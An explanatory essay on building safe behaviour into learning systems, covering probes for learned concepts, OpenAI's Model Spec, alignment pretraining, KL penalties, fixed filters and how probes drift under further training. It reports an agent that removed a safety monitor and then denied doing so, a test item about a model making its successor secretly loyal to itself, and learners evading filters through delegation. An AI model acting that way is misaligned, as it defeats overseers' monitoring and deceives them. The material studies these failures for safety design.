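Nearly all the networks in these experiments learned from things that people wrote, photographed or chose to describe. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* argues that their shared structure may therefore reflect human biology, culture and conditions on Earth, rather than something any learner would find. Huh and colleagues themselves suggest that researchers' preference for human-like systems may partly explain it. The simulations and sleep recordings are some evidence that the agreement extends beyond photographs. However, the text networks learned from descriptions that a language model had rewritten, and language models learn mostly from human writing.

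A cleaning robot with a low camera might know children mainly as pairs of moving feet. If it learned mostly to avoid obstacles, its concept of a child might be closest to its concepts of chair legs and cats, whereas a template drawn from human writing would put "child" near "school" and "parent". Matching the template to the robot's concepts could attach "stop" to the wrong concept. Huh and colleagues limit their argument to systems that perform well on many tasks, because a system with one narrow purpose may do better with shortcuts.

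Balestriero and LeCun's first paper makes part of this precise. Let *K*₁ and *K*₂ be tables of how often each learner's training pairs link any two states of the world, adjusted for how common the states are. Even after the best rotation, the typical distance between the two learners' embeddings may be as large as

(2√2 / δ) × ‖*K*₁ − *K*₂‖.

The double bars stand for the square root of the sum of the squared differences between the tables. The number δ is the gap in strength between the weakest pattern the second learner keeps and the strongest it drops. So if a robot's goals lead it to treat different things as related, the guarantee weakens, and it weakens faster when δ is small. The formula gives only an upper limit, and in 300 randomly generated worlds, the actual distance was never more than 18% of that limit.

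The theorem also does not cover networks that predict the results of their own actions, and a household robot would probably need one. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence among such networks as largely unexplored.

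## Adding behaviour after learning, and keeping it

A designer can match a template to a learner's concepts only after the learner has formed them. By then, it is simpler to train the behaviour into the finished network, as developers of language models do. During pretraining on text, the network forms concepts of children, danger and politeness. In post-training, developers show it examples of good answers, reward it for answers that people or other models rate highly, and teach it to follow written instructions.

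Adding behaviour after learning makes grounding much easier. The designer can look for the learned concept of a child, or just use the word "child", instead of guessing before training which hidden units will come to represent one.

### Finding a concept with a probe

A linear probe is a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity. Its score for an input is

*s* = *w*·*x* + *b* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ + *b*,

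where the *x*ᵢ are the activities of the units in one layer, and the weights *w*ᵢ and the constant *b* come from labelled examples. To find a robot's concept of a child, the designer would show the trained network scenes with and without children, record the activity each time, and adjust *w* and *b* until the score is positive for the first group and negative for the second. The concept can be in unit 3, in unit 17 or spread across fifty units, because the fitting procedure works out which units matter. The designer can then connect the score to the brakes.

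Finding a concept in a trained network can take few examples. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, fitted probes for harmful requests in 12 small language models, using 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. On average, a harmful request scored higher than a harmless one about 98% of the time. The probes caught about 80% of harmful requests when the threshold was set so that 1% of harmless ones raised a false alarm. They worked equally well on versions of the models altered to no longer refuse harmful requests. A network can therefore represent harm without responding to it, so a designer who has found a concept still has to attach the response.

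A probe finds whatever separates the labelled examples, which may not be exactly the intended concept. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on 450 requests in which the same alarming words appear in both harmful and harmless requests, such as killing a person and killing a Python process (a running program). The probes clearly outperformed classifiers that saw only the words. But on a different collection, they flagged 29% to 42% of the requests that sounded harmful but weren't. Tsatsos concludes that the probes partly respond to the appearance of harm. A probe for children might similarly learn to detect toys if most of the children in its examples were holding them.

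Probes also need labels, and Pickett and colleagues assumed that nobody would supply any once their trash robot was working. A designer could label a few hundred scenes before delivery, but the robot would have to form its concepts first. A robot with different sensors would also need a new probe.

### Naming a concept in words

The designer can skip the search with a network that has learned from human text, because the network has already connected the word "child" with its concept of a child. OpenAI relies on this in its Model Spec, a public document that describes in ordinary language how its models should behave. The October 2026 version organises the guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to "exercise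 good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI kept firm safety boundaries but retired most of its detailed style rules.

A principle can cover cases that nobody listed. "Minimise harm" could make a robot stop for a toddler, a cat or somebody on crutches, whereas a response wired to "child" covers only the toddler. But the designer then depends on the network's concept of harm, including any mistakes in it.

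The change is smaller than the five values suggest. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) found the two versions similar in philosophy and practice. The new version keeps the absolute prohibitions and the basic order of priority among instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. Mowshowitz contrasts this with the constitution the AI company Anthropic wrote for its Claude models, a document that emphasises character. He also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they teach little about hard cases. The Spec also limits the use of judgment. It warns against models that follow instructions only literally, but also against models that decide privately what somebody "really" wants.

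Post-training has to turn written principles into behaviour, and OpenAI is still exploring new methods for doing so. When it tested its models against an earlier version of the Spec, the later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance, and the company says its current models don't yet fully reflect the new version.

### Choosing what the network reads

Developers can also influence behaviour earlier, through the pretraining data. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch and varied only the text about AI in the training data. Web text contains many stories and articles about AI systems that deceive people or seize power. A model trained on this text might predict that an AI assistant behaves that way, and then behave that way itself when told that it is one.

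The researchers removed most text about AI from one model's training data. They added synthetic documents to the data of two others, where these made up about 1% of the total. The documents described AI systems behaving either badly or well in difficult situations. The researchers then gave each model thousands of questions with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, meaning it went against what the developers or users wanted. For example, a model designing its successor could make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the current model's goals. The questions came in two sets, and the added documents covered only the situations in the first.

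| Pretraining data | Misaligned choices, covered situations | Misaligned choices, other situations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Stories of AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Stories of AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples worked much better than removing bad ones. This is probably because many of the good examples described an AI system considering the harmful action and rejecting it, while the filtered data contained few such situations. Tice and colleagues connect this with 2025 studies by Maini and colleagues and by Li and colleagues, in which including some toxic text in pretraining led to safer models because the models learned to represent what they should avoid.

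The effect persisted after post-training. When the models were instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the one trained on examples of AI systems behaving well chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the one trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on bad examples also did better than the ordinary one, so imitation of the AI systems described in the training text can't be the whole explanation.

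Random answers would be misaligned 50% of the time, so the ordinary model, at 45%, may have had little preference either way, and the added documents may have given it one. The test consists of single questions with two options, and Tice and colleagues accept that it measures tendencies in simplified situations and that their models are too weak for realistic tests of harmful action. The extra data lowered scores on general tests of ability by 2 to 4 percentage points.

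Models that saw the good examples only in the last 1% of training before post-training made misaligned choices 15.2% of the time after post-training, compared with 13.2% for models that saw them throughout. This suggests that, for language models at least, developers can wait until a model has learned the relevant concepts before adding the behaviour, and get nearly the same result.

### What a designer loses by waiting

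Waiting to add a behaviour until after learning is riskier when the learner acts while it learns. Developers can keep a half-trained language model away from users, but a robot that learns while driving around a house starts without any concept of a child. Until it learns that concept, developers can't use a probe or written principle to control how it behaves around children, so it needs a bumper switch, a crude detector or somebody watching it. Designers can shorten this dangerous period by training the network on recordings before it controls the wheels.

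A learner that has never seen human text shares no words with its designer, so "Do not harm children" is just a string of symbols to it. The designer could take the meaning of some words from a language model, as *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) did for programs that play Atari games. A language model supplied a general measure of relations such as "left of", and each program adjusted it while playing. In *Kangaroo*, being left of a ladder came to require being on the same platform as well. In *Skiing*, the learned measure extended diagonally above the flags, since a skier has to steer early.

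The training combined the game's reward with a reward for agreeing with the language model's version. Too much weight on agreement limited the score, and too little left the program with relations that no longer matched their names. The programs also received a list of objects with their types and coordinates, which a trash module wouldn't have, so the language model could define "left of" using numbers whose meaning was already known.

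### A penalty for leaving the built-in policy

Whether a behaviour comes from a fixed circuit, post-training or pretraining data, later learning can change it. A common way to limit the change is to reward the learner for doing well but charge it for departing from a reference policy, which may be the behaviour it started with. Suppose that in some situation the reference policy π₀ chooses action *a* with probability π₀(*a*), and that *Q*(*a*) is the total future reward the learner expects from that action. The learner looks for the probabilities π(*a*) that maximise

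Σₐ π(*a*)*Q*(*a*) − β Σₐ π(*a*) ln( π(*a*)/π₀(*a*) ).

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero if the two policies are identical and grows as they move apart. The number β, which is greater than zero, sets the price of moving. To find the maximum:

1. The probabilities must add up to 1, so subtract λ(Σₐ π(*a*) − 1), where λ is a constant to be worked out later.
2. Set the derivative with respect to each π(*a*) to zero: *Q*(*a*) − β ln( π(*a*)/π₀(*a*) ) − β − λ = 0.
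3. Rearrange: π(*a*) = π₀(*a*) exp(*Q*(*a*)/β) × exp(−1 − λ/β).

The last factor is the same for every action and only makes the probabilities add up to 1, so π(*a*) is proportional to π₀(*a*) exp(*Q*(*a*)/β).

Suppose a robot's built-in policy stops for a child with probability 0.99 and drives on with probability 0.01. If the robot expects *d* more reward from driving on than from stopping, the two actions become equally likely when 0.01 × exp(*d*/β) = 0.99. This gives *d* = β ln 99, or about 4.6 if β is 1.

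| Extra reward expected from driving on | Chance of stopping, β = 1 | Chance of stopping, β = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 2 | 93% | 97% |
| 4.6 | 50% | 91% |
| 7 | 8% | 75% |
| 10 | 0.4% | 40% |

If the robot receives a reward of 0.1 for every second of cleaning, and nothing else in its reward depends on the child, it loses 4.6 in reward by waiting 46 seconds. With β at 1, it would then be as likely to drive on as to stop. Doubling β doubles the wait at which the two are equally likely, but also keeps the robot closer to its built-in policy everywhere else, including in tasks where that policy works poorly. The designer could avoid this by using a high β only near children, which again requires a way to detect them.

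The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with π₀ as the prior. Unlike accumulating evidence, though, the value of an action doesn't grow just because training continues. As long as the rewards stay the same, the learner settles on a compromise between π₀ and the rewards and keeps it.

If π₀ gives the action "driving on" a probability of exactly zero, the product is zero whatever the reward, so the action never appears. Neural networks don't normally produce exact zeros, because the usual formula for turning their outputs into probabilities gives every action at least a small positive probability. To get an exact zero, the designer has to remove the action from the available choices.

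In practice, the penalty also applies only to situations that come up in further training. If the robot meets no children during that training, its response to them can change as a side effect of other learning, without any penalty.

### Fixed filters and frozen parts

A fixed filter between the learner and the motors blocks any command that breaks a rule. Some filters need no learned concepts. For instance, a limit on wheel speed depends only on the motor command, whose location in the system is fixed. A filter that blocks driving when a child is in front needs a detector or probe to identify the child, and is only as reliable as that detector or probe.

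Suppose a child's foot is caught under the robot, and the robot correctly estimates that rolling back will earn 10 more reward than staying put. Under the penalty, with β at 1 and the same built-in policy, it rolls back 99.6% of the time. A filter that forbids all movement near children would keep it on the foot. But if the robot wrongly estimates that finishing the floor will earn 10 more than stopping, it drives on 99.6% of the time under the penalty, and the filter would stop it. Under the penalty, a large enough difference in estimated reward overrides the rule, whether the estimate is right or wrong.

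A third option is to freeze part of the network, so that further training can't change it.

| Method | If the rule is right but the learner's values are wrong | If the rule is wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Penalty | Fails once the error in value is large enough | The learner overrides it when enough is at stake |
| Fixed filter | Blocks the action | Blocks the better action too, whatever that costs |
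| Frozen part | Keeps its response, but the rest of the network may learn to outweigh it | The mistake stays until somebody changes it |

A filter therefore suits rules with few good exceptions, while a penalty suits rules of thumb. The designer can use both, for instance by setting an absolute limit on speed and penalising departures from the usual route.

A learner may also get around a filter indirectly. A robot that can't push a door open itself may learn to ask somebody else to do it. According to Mowshowitz, the new Model Spec includes a written instruction not to get around restrictions through delegation or indirect action. The learner must also be unable to tamper with the filter. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed a week earlier that one of its agents removed a safety monitor and then denied doing so.

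### Trained animals that slipped back into instinct

Sometimes a built-in behaviour returns after training has apparently replaced it. Keller and Marian Breland trained animals commercially, using food as a reward. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes animals that learned a trick, performed it well for a while and then got worse at it, although they were still earning food. Pigs that had learned to carry coins to a piggy bank began dropping them on the way and rooting at them with their snouts.

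A raccoon learned to pick up two coins and put them in a container. According to JoVE's *Instinctive drift*, it became less and less willing to let go of the coins and rubbed them together instead, as raccoons do with food. The rubbing brought no reward and delayed its meal.

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) describe the common pattern, in which behaviour closely linked to food began to appear before the food arrived, in response to things that had previously meant nothing to the animal. They compare this to Pavlovian conditioning, in which an animal learns that one thing signals another and starts reacting to the signal. On this account, further training caused the problem, because the more often coins led to food, the more strongly they set off the raccoon's built-in way of handling food.

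The penalty formula describes a different process. With a fixed π₀ and fixed rewards, a behaviour should settle and then stop changing. In the raccoon, the built-in tendency grew stronger as the coin became a signal for food, so in the formula's terms π₀ changed. This resembles Byrnes's account of the fear of spiders, where a learned cue comes to trigger a fixed reaction, except that the raccoon's reaction interfered with the trained behaviour.

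The Brelands' animals show that built-in responses can withstand a great deal of reward for doing something else, which is encouraging for a designer. But learning can also attach those responses to the wrong things. A robot built to stop for children might start stopping at the sound of a school bus, if children usually appear soon afterwards. The Brelands reported observations from their business rather than controlled experiments, so their work is good evidence that this happens but little evidence of how often.

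Language models may show something similar. Tice and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Ji and colleagues, which found that models resist further training and tend to revert to behaviour from pretraining. That behaviour is learned, not instinctive, but the finding suggests that behaviour added in post-training can be less stable than behaviour from pretraining.

### When the learned concept moves

A fixed circuit can also fail because the network around it changes. The designer fits a probe's weights to the location where the network represents a concept at that time. If further training moves the representation, the probe still reads from the old location.

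The formula for a probe shows how much movement it can tolerate. In an invented example, the average activity for scenes with children is 4 units from the average for other scenes, and the probe reads along the line between them. Each group has a standard deviation of 1 along that line. If training rotates the line by an angle θ around its midpoint, the separation the probe measures falls to 4 cos θ.

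| Rotation | Separation the probe sees | Scenes it gets wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 4.0 | 2% |
| 17° | 3.8 | 3% |
| 35° | 3.3 | 5% |
| 73° | 1.2 | 28% |
| 90° | 0 | 50% |

These angles come from real models. Tsatsos fitted probes to four pretrained models and applied them unchanged to versions that developers had trained further. The direction that separated safe from unsafe requests had turned by 17° to 35°, but the probes worked about as well as before. Llorente-Saguer found the same in three families of models. In the fourth, Gemma-3, post-training turned the direction by 73°. With false alarms held at 1%, a newly fitted probe caught 75.1% of harmful requests, so the concept was still there, but the old probe caught only 17.5%.

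A probe's accuracy also depends on where in the network it reads. *Represented but misread* (2026) tested probes for identifying who had written a text. Probes fitted to the pretrained models lost little accuracy on the post-trained models when they read the activity at the words of the text. At the last position, where the answer forms, even probes fitted to the post-trained model often read the information less well than before post-training. Post-training seems to have changed mainly how the models used the information. It might therefore be better to attach a probe close to the input, although an abstract concept may not have formed there yet.

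Further training can make a probe useless. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, kept training small networks after fitting probes to them, and within 1,500 steps the probes did little better than guessing. Dingeto then ran the same inputs through the old and new versions of a network and fitted a linear map, plus a constant shift, from one set of activities to the other. This restored the probes in all nine cases without any labels, which shows that the information was still there. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss, so the concepts had also stretched or skewed. A designer using this method on a robot has to keep a copy of the old network and repeat the correction regularly.

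### Behaviour changes faster than concepts

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured how quickly a network loses a behaviour and how quickly it loses the concepts behind it. They trained a small language model on English and French, then on English only. The model almost stopped producing French well before the hundredth step of English-only training, but its internal representation of French remained largely intact until after that step. If French returned to the training data before then, the model recovered it immediately.

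Luo and colleagues used an artificial grammar to study why further training changes what a model produces faster than what it can understand. They left out half of the ways to expand each symbol from the further training, and the model soon stopped using them. It could still understand them in its input, and lost that ability only after orders of magnitude more training. Luo and colleagues attribute the fast change to updates that all push in the same direction, and the slow one to random noise in the updates.

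Suppose each step changes a weight by about η, the learning rate. After *t* steps in the same direction, the weight has moved by η*t*. If the steps go randomly up and down, it has typically moved by only η√*t*. Moving a distance *D* takes *D*/η steps in the first case and (*D*/η)² in the second. Training at a tenth of the learning rate should therefore make the behaviour last 10 times as many steps and the concepts 100 times as many. The experiments with different learning rates fitted both predictions.

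Adding a pull towards the original weights slowed the loss of the concepts, and sometimes prevented it, but the behaviour disappeared as quickly as before. So protecting the robot's concept of a child in this way doesn't protect its habit of stopping. A penalty on changes in behaviour has the opposite weakness. It doesn't stop a concept from moving away from the probe that reads it, because the hidden units can trade places without changing any output.

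A designer who relies on a probe may therefore need both kinds of protection, or a probe that keeps learning, as Byrnes's short-term predictor does. A crude detector for children could supply the new labels, but if no child visits the house for a year, the probe gets no correct examples to learn from, while the concept may continue to drift.
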